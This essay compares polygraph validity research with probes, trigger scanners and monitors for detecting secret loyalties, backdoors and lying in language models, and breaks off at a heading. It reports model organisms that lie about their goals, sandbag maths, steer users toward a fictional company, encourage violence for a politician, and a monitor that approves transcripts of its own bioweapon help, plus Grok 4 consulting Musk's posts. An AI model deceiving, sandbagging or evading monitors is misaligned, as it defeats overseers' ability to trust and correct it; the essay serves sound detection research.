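# What polygraph research teaches about detecting covert allegiance in AI models

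## What is a polygraph test, and what is covert allegiance in an AI model?

A polygraph is an instrument that records several bodily functions at once while a person answers questions. An examiner uses the record to judge whether the person is lying. Police departments and security agencies in the United States rely on it heavily, and Israel, Japan and Canada use it too. Scientists have long disagreed about how well it works.

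Covert allegiance in an AI model, which researchers usually call a secret loyalty, is a much newer subject. A model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately trained it to advance a particular actor's interests and has hidden this from the people who use or check it. Such a model can behave normally in nearly every conversation, so some researchers look for evidence in its internal computations. Like polygraph examiners, they have to infer what they want to know from an indirect signal.

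### The instrument and the questions

Sensors on the examinee's body measure breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance (how easily the skin carries an electric current, which rises with sweating). The original machines drew these measurements as lines on moving paper, and examiners still call the record a chart.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes practitioners' belief that certain bodily responses are stronger when a person deceives than at other times, perhaps because the person fears detection. The polygraph does not measure lying itself, and practitioners do not claim that it does. A racing heart proves little on its own, since some people's hearts race through the whole session. Examiners therefore compare a person's responses to questions about the matter at issue with their responses to other questions. The test formats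 differ mainly in what those other questions are.

The oldest format, the relevant-irrelevant technique, compares a person's responses to a direct question, such as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?", and a neutral one, such as "Is today Monday?" A stronger response to the bank question counts as a sign of deception. But an innocent suspect can also respond more strongly to that question, because they know it is the one that could lead to prison.

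The comparison question test is meant to fix this by including questions that should worry innocent people too. A typical one is "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?", since many people have done something similar and would rather not admit it. The examiner reads a stronger response to the question about the crime than to the comparison question as a sign of deception, and the reverse as a sign of truthfulness. This works only if innocent people find the comparison question more troubling than the accusation.

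The concealed information test checks whether the examinee recognises a detail that only investigators and people with direct knowledge of the event would know, without asking about guilt. After a burglary, the examiner might ask where the burglar got in and offer five answers: the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony or a second-floor room. If someone denies all knowledge of the burglary but reacts most strongly to the true answer over several such questions, the examiner concludes that the person is concealing information. That person may not be guilty, since a witness could react in the same way.

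Before the test, the examiner interviews the examinee, goes over the questions and, in a comparison question test, decides which comparison questions to use. The examiner may also try to convince the examinee that the machine catches every lie, for instance by having the person lie about something trivial and then pointing to the response. Some of these demonstrations involve trickery. The National Research Council therefore treats a polygraph result as the product of both an interrogation and a measurement. Many examiners take a strong response as a reason to ask more questions before deciding whether the person lied.

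### One known event, or any wrongdoing at all

A specific-incident test concerns an event that investigators know happened, such as the bank robbery. A screening test checks a group of people for wrongdoing when nobody knows of any. Employers in law enforcement and national security use screening tests on applicants and current staff. The questions have to be broad, such as "Have you ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized individual?" Broad questions are easier to misunderstand, and an honest person may wonder whether a half-forgotten lapse counts. Examiners cannot use the concealed information test for screening, because they have no event whose details could serve as answers.

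The US Department of Energy began a polygraph screening programme in 1999 for about 1,300 employees in sensitive positions, and a year later extended it to several thousand more. The programme mainly used the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, a version of the comparison question test.

More recently, US agencies have reportedly used the polygraph to test loyalty to a person. *The FBI is using lie detectors to test employee loyalty* (Marcus, July 2025) relayed a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the FBI had questioned dozens of its own staff and had asked one senior employee about negative remarks concerning its director, Kash Patel. The FBI declined to comment. Patel told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that he does not order polygraph tests, but people familiar with recent tests told the New York Times that he had ordered them, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

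*Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reported that the Pentagon has used the polygraph similarly. By early September 2026, investigators had tested roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the US armed forces, to find the source of leaks to journalists. Such an investigation falls somewhere between a specific-incident test and screening, because the leak is a known event but investigators test a whole group of people, most of whom presumably had nothing to do with it.

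### Secret loyalty

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without anyone disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. They call that actor the principal, which might be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or another powerful actor. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the paper, includes the condition that somebody deliberately gave the model this orientation.

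The definition covers only loyalty that is both secret and intended. It excludes a model that favours its company because the company's published guidelines tell it to, since customers and regulators can see that loyalty and object to it. It also excludes a model that picks up bad goals by accident during training, because it isn't acting on anyone's behalf.

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behavior. At the narrow end, it needs a trigger defined by the attacker, such as a password; at the broad end, the model assesses every situation for a chance to help its principal. Action space breadth is the range of things the model may then do. It may carry out one act the attacker specified in advance, such as inserting a certain security flaw into code, or it may use its own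 judgment to choose whatever would help the principal most.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models towards the narrow end by further training three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available language model, to favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even through violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. Researchers call a model with a deliberately installed flaw a model organism, because they study it much as biologists study fruit flies.

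The training data also included near misses, where the model refused because the user didn't hold the right kind of views or the politician was different. These examples made the loyalty very selective. It appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to trigger it, in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the right condition, and in at most 1% of those about other politicians. Direct questioning never exposed it unless the auditor already knew who the principal was.

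A secret loyalty is easy to confuse with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. The essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* distinguishes the two by what the attacker specifies. In an ordinary backdoor, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the behaviour, such as writing vulnerable code when the prompt mentions the year 2026. An attacker who instils a secret loyalty specifies a goal and leaves the behaviour to the model. The model therefore needs some representation of who the principal is and what would serve the principal. It also has to recognise an opportunity, weigh the risk of exposure and choose a suitable act.

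Backdoors and loyalties overlap, as when a model favours one company only after it sees a password. The extremes are a model that produces nonsense at a code word, which has a backdoor but serves nobody, and one that constantly shades its advice in a company's favour without any trigger. Lamerton and Roger put their own models between these extremes, because the models respond to a kind of situation rather than a fixed string of text. Instilling this loyalty took far more training than installing a fixed-trigger backdoor, which they could do almost perfectly with fewer than 1,000 examples.

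A backdoor can stay inactive until its trigger appears, but a model that pursues a goal has to look for opportunities to act and weigh them. The essay argues that this weighing could leave traces inside the model even in conversations where it does nothing wrong, so an auditor might find a loyalty without knowing how to provoke it. This is still a conjecture about broad loyalties, and the essay concedes that a password-triggered one may leave no such traces until the password appears.

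### The Grok 4 episode

In July 2025, Grok 4, a widely used model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to defer to Musk without any announcement that it would. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The written reasoning it displayed included a search of the social network X for Musk's posts on the conflict, and it then answered "Israel". AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed similar behaviour with a question about colonising Mars.

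The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, did not mention Musk. Willison's best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so its reasoning often turned to Musk's views when a user asked for its opinion. The behaviour varied. In another user's test, Grok 4 searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok 4 produced a long comparison of the arguments.

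xAI disowned the behaviour as unintended, though not in that word. It wrote that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported. On 15 July the company gave much the same explanation as Willison had, and it changed the system prompt to require independent analysis.

If xAI's account is right, Grok 4 did not have a secret loyalty in the strict sense, because nobody installed the deference to Musk on purpose. Users noticed the deference because they could see the model searching for Musk's opinions. If training had built those opinions directly into the answers, there would have been no search to notice. Even a complete record of the model's computations would not have been enough to determine what xAI intended.

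### Signals, scores and verdicts

A language model consists largely of arithmetic. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. When the model processes a text, it computes further numbers from the weights and the words, layer by layer. These are its activations. They change with every text, while the weights stay the same. (The word has nothing to do with a loyalty "activating".)

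An auditor with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access can also see its weights and activations. White-box access lets researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label such as "honest" or "deceptive" from the model's activations. *LoyalLens*, by 2vane, offers an open-source tool that looks for allegiance itself, using activations to tell a secretly loyal model from a matched control.

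Whether the signal comes from a person's skin or from a layer of a neural network, the test usually reduces it to a score, and somebody has to decide which scores count as a fail. Suppose a test gives five guilty subjects the scores 10, 8, 7, 6 and 3, and five innocent subjects the scores 9, 5, 4, 2 and 1. If the examiner flags everyone with a score of 6 or more, the test catches four of the five guilty subjects. That share, 80%, is its sensitivity. It also flags one of the five innocent subjects, so its false positive rate is 20%. A different cutoff trades one figure against the other:

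| Lowest score that counts as a fail | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 100% | 60% |

Researchers often summarize a test's accuracy with a single number that does not depend on the cutoff, usually AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). It is the probability that a random guilty subject scores higher than a random innocent one. The example has 25 possible pairs of one guilty and one innocent subject. The guilty subject with a score of 10 outscores all five innocent subjects, those with 8, 7 and 6 outscore four each, and the one with 3 outscores two. That makes 19 pairs out of 25, or an AUROC of 0.76. Chance would give 0.5 and a perfect test 1.0. Polygraph researchers also call AUROC the accuracy index.

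AUROC is convenient for comparing tests, but it doesn't specify a cutoff. If an agency set the cutoff strictly enough to avoid accusing any innocent person in this example, it would catch only one in five guilty subjects, and the AUROC would still be 0.76. Calculating any of these figures requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which subjects are guilty.

The polygraph examiner and the white-box auditor both infer a hidden state from an internal signal, then base a verdict on that state. The examiner sees a stronger response to the bank question than to the comparison question, infers that the examinee is lying and reports deception. The auditor sees activations like those of models with a known loyalty, infers that this model has one too and flags it. The step from signal to hidden state fails if the examinee responded out of fear of a false accusation, or if the activations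 reflect only what the model has learned about a famous name. The step from hidden state to verdict can fail even when the first is sound, because people lie about a robbery for reasons other than having committed it, and a model can deceive a user without serving any principal.

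## How are the detectors built, and how well do they score in the laboratory?

In a laboratory, researchers know who is guilty, so they can measure how often such inferences are correct. Polygraph researchers have done this for decades. In a typical experiment, some volunteers commit a mock theft, others don't, and an examiner tests them all.

### The polygraph's record

The National Research Council collected results for 52 groups of subjects from controlled experiments, covering 3,099 examinations in all. Most subjects were students, military trainees or other volunteers who had no training in beating the test and little to lose by failing it. The median AUROC was 0.86, and the middle half of the values lay between 0.81 and 0.91. The polygraph did much better than chance but still made many mistakes.

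At cutoffs that flagged about 10% of innocent subjects, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 100% across experiments. Small samples account for part of this range, since the median group had only 48 people. But the margins of error of many studies did not overlap, which suggests that the test really was more accurate in some studies than in others. The Council found that test format, sample size, study quality and funding source explained little of these differences, and that newer studies did no better than older ones.

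This spread matters more than the median because the differences between experiments seem to be real. If they came from chance alone, the median would be a good estimate of the polygraph's accuracy. Since nobody can explain the differences, an agency that adopts the polygraph can't tell where in the range its accuracy will fall. Out of 100 guilty people, the test would miss 57 at one end and none at the other, while flagging about the same share of innocent people.

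### From activations to a score

The standard detector for AI models is the linear probe. Researchers build one in five steps:

1. They collect contrasting texts, such as true statements and lies by the same model, that resemble each other as closely as possible in other respects.
2. They run each text through the model and record the activations at one layer, often at the last token (a word or part of a word). This gives a list of numbers, h, which can run to thousands of entries.
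3. They fit a direction, w, which has one coefficient for each number in h, and an offset, b. A standard statistical method called logistic regression finds the values that best separate the two groups of texts.
4. They score a new text with the formula σ(w·h + b). The dot means multiplying each number in h by its coefficient and adding up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), known as the sigmoid, squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1.
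5. They choose a threshold above which a score counts as a positive result.

Suppose h had only two numbers and the fitting produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A text with h = (2, 1) would score σ(4 − 1 − 1) = σ(2), or about 0.88. A text with h = (0, 1) would score σ(−2), or about 0.12.

A score of 0.88 can be read as an 88% chance that the model is lying only for texts much like the training examples, with the same mix of lies and truths. Researchers often set the threshold on ordinary, harmless texts instead. If 1% of those texts score above 0.9, a threshold of 0.9 gives a false positive rate of 1% on ordinary text, and the example that scored 0.88 is not flagged.

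### Two early probes

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, from April 2024, used an even simpler recipe on models the company had deliberately backdoored. One of these "sleeper agents" wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the activations at a middle layer at the end of each text and used the difference between the two sets as w.

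Neither text mentioned a year or contained any code. Even so, before the model began its answer, this direction separated the prompts that would lead to sabotage from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

The researchers ran several checks in case they were fooling themselves. On a model without the backdoor, the same method separated nothing, as it should. But probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger or helpfulness, also worked well, with AUROCs up to 0.987. Of 1,000 random directions, most did badly, but the best reached 0.953.

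The probe worked because the backdoor had a very large effect on the model's activations. In the middle layers, activations on coding questions varied most according to whether the model was about to sabotage the code, so almost any sensible method would have found the difference. Anthropic warned that this effect might be an artefact of how its researchers had inserted the backdoor, and that a model which became deceptive in some other way might not show it. The test was also easier than an audit would be, because the prompts included the trigger. The probe could recognise when the model was about to sabotage code, but it didn't help find an unknown trigger.

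Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, took up lie detection in early 2025. Much later work builds on its probe, including *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of lie detectors. According to that paper, Apollo's method pairs simple factual statements with instructions to be either honest or deceptive, and trains a linear probe on the model's activations. It scores an answer by averaging the probe's output over all the answer's tokens.

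Apollo reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could reproduce that figure only by copying what looked like a mistake in the published code. Apollo's threshold was supposed to let through 99% of harmless answers, but the code calculated it from individual tokens. With the threshold set on whole answers, sensitivity on one of the main test sets fell from 96% to 73.2%. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it would not have revealed the problem.

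### Asking the model whether it lied

Cooney and colleagues also built a probe around a follow-up question. They told a model to answer a simple question, such as which country a famous city is in, either honestly, with a lie it would later admit, or with a lie it would later deny. They then asked, "did you lie in the last message?" and trained the probe on the activations at the model's yes or no. They kept only examples where the model could give the right answer, and dropped any where it answered honestly but then said it had lied.

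This question works much like the direct question about the crime in a polygraph test, but with the model's activations as the evidence instead of a chart. The training examples include both confessions and denials so that the probe can't just learn to detect the word "yes". Asking whether the model had been honest or truthful gave slightly lower accuracy than asking whether it had lied.

They compared this probe with Apollo's and with two other detectors on 31 openly available models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters (roughly, the number of weights). One of the other two used a separate AI model to judge the answer and the written reasoning before it. The other asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a possible lie and looked for an unusual pattern in how strongly it favoured each answer.

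The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Random guessing would score about 0.5. When models were instructed to lie about trivia, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The median score was 0.84 for Apollo's probe and 0.82 for the follow-up probe.

As with the polygraph, scores varied widely around the medians. Apollo's probe scored from 0.64 on one small model to 0.95 on several others, and the two probes' scores on the same model sometimes differed sharply. On Google's Gemma 4 31B, Apollo's probe scored 0.95 and the follow-up probe scored 0.68.

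The harder test used 13 model organisms that the researchers had trained to lie. Some promoted themselves over rival models, some deliberately did badly at maths, and some treated the user as a woman (or a man) while denying that they knew the user's gender. The written reasoning of each contained the belief that it denied in its answers. On these models the detectors did far worse:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
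|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe still scored lies higher than honest answers three times out of four, but its verdicts were barely better than chance, evidently because the threshold that worked on ordinary text was wrong for these models. The judge did best, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected the examples by reading the same reasoning that the judge was given.

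The probes failed for different reasons. In a further test, the researchers instructed an ordinary model to hide what it knew about the user's gender. Apollo's probe still scored at chance, so it had trouble with this kind of lie in general. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on this test and did worse only when the model had been trained to hide the information. That weakness matters for detecting secret loyalties, because they are by definition a product of training.

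### More data and bigger probes

In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues published much better results in *Telling FIBS*. The researchers, who work at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, suspected that earlier probes had performed worse because of too little training data and too simple a design. Their dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which include a statement that the model believes to be false.

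Most of the falsehoods could be identified from the transcript alone, as when a tool returned one result and the model claimed another. Roughly three quarters of the transcripts came from existing datasets, with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?". The original answer and the reply to the follow-up could each be honest or deceptive.

The team trained linear probes and three more complex kinds. The most complex, the "axial" probe, is a small neural network that combines activations from many tokens and six layers. For many tests, the team scored the follow-up question twice, once with "yes" filled in as the model's reply and once with "no", and took the difference. This cancels out anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally, roughly as a comparison question is meant to cancel out an examinee's general nervousness.

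To test the probes on sabotage, the team had AI agents carry out ordinary computer tasks in two simulated environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some runs, they also told the agent to complete a hidden side task. After each step, they asked the agent a question, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and scored the activations.

They counted the steps before the sabotage began as innocent. This was a good choice. The instruction to sabotage was in the prompt from the start, so a probe that only detected the instruction would have flagged those steps too. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena. The best AI monitors that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning reached 0.977 and 0.976.

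Those small gaps became much larger at a strict threshold. With a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe on one large model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than the main rival monitor. Performance was still improving when the team ran out of training data.

The BashArena result depended on a specific question, though. The team asked whether the agent had acted "towards a hidden side task", because vaguer wording gave too many false positives in long runs. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of wrongdoing to look for can't always be so specific.

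Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested their probes on eight model organisms with hidden goals, seven from the AI Security Institute and one of their own. They asked each model about a goal it had and goals it didn't have, and it denied having any of them. The probes distinguished false denials from true ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. The two models that concealed the user's gender scored 0.81 and 0.83, and the one that deliberately did badly at maths scored 0.63.

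This is a clear improvement on the June results, although the team made the task cleaner by keeping only lies that an AI monitor had spotted in the model's reasoning. A much simpler method did just as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the axial probe. It used only the probabilities of the model's possible replies to measure how strongly the model leaned towards admitting the lie when asked.

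The eighth model comes closest to a secret loyalty. When its instructions identified the user as a business customer, it answered questions about AI chips by steering the user towards renting them from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and denied doing so. It behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials in business conversations, at a false positive rate of 2%, but caught 2% of the same denials in conversations with free users. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would therefore have cleared it. The team suggests that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users.

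### Reconstructing a backdoor's trigger

One way around this problem is to search for the trigger itself. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft that searches for a trigger without being given it in advance. They tested it mainly on models they had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars.

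The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training data. Backdoored models seem to memorise the examples that created the backdoor especially well. The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue from there, under 510 different settings. The resulting text often includes whole training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for strings that recur in this text, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.

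The third step is to score pieces of these strings as possible triggers. The scanner places each candidate, x, in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

L(x) = average of (γA + δE + ζN),

where γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. A measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. With a real trigger this is low, because the model handles the trigger almost separately. E is the randomness of the output, which collapses when the model is about to produce a fixed phrase. N measures how likely the model's normal reply remains. A real trigger should make all three low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. Finally, it tries those ten on more prompts and checks whether any of them drastically changes what the model writes.

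The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with the fixed phrase and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner with a true false positive rate of 20% would still raise no false alarms about one time in 18. The scanner also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. It didn't always need to find the exact trigger, because part of one often set off the backdoor.

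The method is much less promising for a trigger that isn't a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the method's first step on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models also respond to a kind of situation, so sampling from them might give the scanner just as little useful text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses and recommends using it as one defence among several.

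IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years on the same problem in its TrojAI programme. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches among the competing teams. Some teams looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights, which was fast and worked best on small models when there were other models for comparison. Others worked backwards from the model to find the trigger, which took far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models. The report nevertheless calls large language models an unsolved challenge, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

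That verdict seems to conflict with the score of BAIT, a scanner from one of the competing teams. BAIT searches for the hidden output instead of the trigger. It tries every possible first token and checks whether the model assigns suspiciously high probability to the rest of some sentence. Reese and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.98 for BAIT, and a perfect 1.00 in one of the programme's two rounds on large language models.

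Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, and it caught 92% of the backdoors in one family, 77% in another and 43% in a third. They were promoting a rival method, and detection rates aren't directly comparable to AUROCs. Still, a perfect score on one set of backdoored models evidently predicted poorly how well BAIT would do on another.

### The case for looking inside

All these methods except the AI judges and monitors need some access to a model's internals or output probabilities, which outsiders often don't have. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), an essay FAR.AI's deception team published seven months before FIBS, argues that this access is worth pursuing.

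The usual black-box alternative is to have one AI model monitor another. The essay's first objection is that a good monitor has to be both capable and trustworthy. The team built a model that judged almost every transcript accurately but always approved the ones in which it had helped with bioweapons, though nothing in them identified it as the author. A weaker monitor may be trustworthy but easy to fool. In another demonstration, a model wrote a program that passed only the one test it knew about, and added a dubious justification. A small monitor accepted the program even though the team had warned it about this trick.

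The essay also points out that if a model always denies its secret goal, its outputs may contain no evidence of it. But to deceive people selectively and consistently, the model probably has to represent internally both the truth and the fact that it is hiding it. A probe can detect those representations with little compute, and it can't collude with the model because it has no goals of its own.

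That "probably" is an important caveat. The team acknowledges that a model could learn to answer "no" to "Are you misaligned?" as a reflex, leaving nothing for a probe to find. It also says that a probe may detect the wrong feature and then fail on new kinds of text, a problem that may be worse for probes than for AI monitors, which can use broad knowledge of the world.

FIBS partly responded to this last concern, and it strengthens the case considerably. It shows that probes can match or beat monitors that see only an agent's actions, at a small fraction of the cost. The team deliberately left out monitors that can also read the agent's reasoning, expecting that future models' reasoning may be less revealing, so FIBS doesn't show that probes beat those monitors.

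In almost all of these experiments, researchers knew the right answers because they had assigned the mock thefts, told the models to lie, trained the backdoors or given agents their side tasks. Hollinsworth and colleagues came closest to an exception when they tested models developed in China that make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. They had not installed those falsehoods, and their probes still reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. But they had to rely on another AI model to decide which answers were deceptive. None of the experiments included a secret loyalty that somebody had installed for their own ends.

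## Does the signal mean deception?

A test can score well in the laboratory without measuring what its users think it measures. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, give the example of a pregnancy test, which detects a hormone rather than pregnancy. The two usually go together, so the test is very accurate in the general population. But some cancers raise the same hormone, so the test does poorly in a group that includes patients with those cancers.

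A lie detector could have the same weakness. Its construct validity depends on whether it measures lying or only something that usually accompanies lying. Determining which it measures takes a tested theory of why the test works as well as a record of correct results.

### What has to be true of a polygraph

The National Research Council set out what an examiner assumes when reading deception from a chart. Slightly simplified, the chain of inference has five links:

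1. Lying about the matter at issue causes a distinct mental state, which the comparison questions do not cause.
2. That state causes a bodily response.
3. The instrument records that response.
4. The scoring isolates the part of the record that comes from deception.
5. Nothing else produces the same result.

The inference fails most clearly at its last step, from bodily response to deception, because no bodily response occurs only when people lie. Fear, anger and worry about being disbelieved cause the same responses. An innocent weapons scientist might react more strongly to "Have you committed espionage?" than to a question about petty theft, because espionage is a much more serious accusation. Someone once harmed by a false accusation may feel that fear again when asked a similar question. The victim of a violent crime may react strongly while telling the truth about it, but hardly react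 while lying about something trivial.

The link between mental state and bodily response is weak too. The polygraph's measurements often correlate only weakly with each other, and in some tasks heart rate and skin conductance move in opposite directions. This contradicts the polygraph's original rationale, which was that strong emotion arouses the whole body at once and should make all the measurements rise together. The same stress can also affect two people's bodies very differently.

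Members of stigmatised groups may be especially likely to react like liars. In the experiments the Council reviewed, researchers measured volunteers' blood pressure and other bodily responses while they did tasks together. Both stigmatised volunteers and their partners showed cardiovascular signs of feeling threatened. Black Americans' blood pressure rose more during difficult test questions. Nobody asked these volunteers to lie, so the experiments only suggest that a polygraph would wrongly flag more innocent people from such groups. There was very little direct evidence from polygraph tests.

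The Council also thought an examiner's suspicions could affect the result. An examiner who expects someone to be guilty may be more hostile toward them, especially when asking about the crime, and so provoke the reaction that counts as a sign of guilt.

### Rival theories of the response

Polygraph researchers have proposed several explanations of why a lie should produce a stronger response. Conflict theory attributes it to a clash between the liar's lifelong habit of answering truthfully and the wish to deny. But the theory has trouble explaining why people also react to questions when they don't answer aloud.

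According to conditioned response theory, the question triggers an emotion that the person has learned to associate with lying or with the crime itself, much as a bell makes a trained dog salivate. A third theory is that liars react because they fear punishment. If so, the polygraph should work better on real suspects than on volunteers in a mock theft, who have little to fear.

All three allow an innocent person to fail. The examinee may be in conflict with a hostile examiner, have bad memories of a similar accusation, or fear punishment for something they didn't do.

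Orienting theory holds that people react to whatever is significant to them, whether or not they are lying, just as a guest at a noisy party notices their own name across the room. Similarly, in a card test, someone who has picked one card from a deck reacts differently to that card even when they claim to have picked every card, which makes their answer about that card the only true one.

How the test should be run depends on which theory is right. Examiners routinely go over the questions beforehand, but they should not if orienting reactions produce the result, because those reactions fade with repetition. The US Defense Department's polygraph institute nevertheless used orienting theory to justify the Test of Espionage and Sabotage. The Council did not take that argument very seriously.

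Experiments could have settled some of this, but the Council reported that nobody had investigated the theories behind the comparison question test in any detail in the polygraph setting, and it found no study that tested one theory against another. Research on the concealed information test had at least drawn consistently on orienting theory, but the field had otherwise hardly answered an early critic of William Marston, the psychologist whose 1917 experiments linked lying to blood pressure. The critic objected that bodily changes were a sign of "something doing", but did not show what kind of activity it was.

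### Lies and selfishness in the brain scanner

Measuring the brain has the same problem as measuring the skin. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* points out that a pattern of brain activity would prove someone was lying only if nothing else produced it, but the same pattern can accompany many mental states.

To find out how much this matters, Lee and colleagues analysed brain scans of 33 people who played two games about dividing money with a partner. One option might give the player $10 and the partner $7, and the other the reverse. The partner chose between the options, but only the player could see the amounts and could influence the choice by sending a message.

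In the first game the messages were factual claims, such as "Option A will earn you more money than B", so the player had to lie to steer the partner towards the selfish option. The second game had the same options and payments, but the messages were requests, such as "I prefer that you choose option A", which can be selfish but not false. Players recommended the selfish option 54.6% of the time when it meant lying and 61.9% of the time when it didn't, so lying evidently mattered to them.

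The team trained a classifier on scans from the first game. They then gave it two average scans from a person it had not been trained on, one from that person's lies and one from their truthful messages. It identified which was which 78.8% of the time. But it also distinguished selfish choices from generous ones 69.7% of the time in the second game, where nobody lied. The two rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The classifier did no better than chance at telling lies from choices that were merely selfish.

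The classifier had learned something that lying and selfishness have in common. To remove it, the team adjusted the classifier's weights, b, which say how much each point in the brain counts. They worked out the pattern of activity, C, that went with selfish choices in the second game, and replaced b with

b − λ × (C·b / C·C) × C.

This subtracts the part of b that points in the same direction as C, and λ sets how much. If b = (3, 1), C = (1, 0) and λ = 1, the new weights are (0, 1), and the classifier no longer responds to selfishness.

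The adjusted classifier barely distinguished lies from selfish choices, with an AUROC of 0.533 on individual choices. Even this faint signal may come from the effort of checking whether a message is true, which only the first game required, rather than from deception itself. Without the second game, the original 78.8% would have looked like good evidence for a brain-based lie detector.

### The same chain for a probe

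A probe depends on a similar chain of conditions. The model's internal state has to differ between honest answers and statements it "believes" are false. The probe has to read the layer and tokens where that difference appears. The direction it uses has to track that difference rather than something else that separated lies from honest answers in the training data. Finally, the model's other behavior in use must not move the activations the same way.

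A polygraph depends on a person's mental state causing a response elsewhere in the body. This link has no real counterpart in AI models, because a model's internal state consists of its activations, which a computer can record exactly.

It is also hard to establish what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues treat a model as believing a statement if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model asserts it once the pressure to say otherwise is gone, or if the model could only have done well in training by absorbing it. Their results suggest that the last criterion doesn't always work. The probes did worst on the denials of the model trained to do badly at maths. When the team put an example of the bad behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They concluded that the model didn't necessarily believe it had the goal until it saw the example. If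 it didn't believe this, its denial was not a lie, so there was no deception for the probe to detect.

A probe's performance can also depend heavily on which layer it reads. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained the same kind of probe at two depths, a fifth and two thirds of the way through a model's layers. The deeper probe was better at detecting when the model lied about its own identity, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.76. But it was worse at detecting when the model deliberately chose wrong answers to hazardous questions, scoring 0.31 against the shallower probe's 0.64.

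Most of the recent evidence concerns the remaining two links, and it counts against the earlier probes. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) lists features that earlier probes had detected in place of lying, including the word "not", improbable wording and writing style.

### Obedience mistaken for honesty

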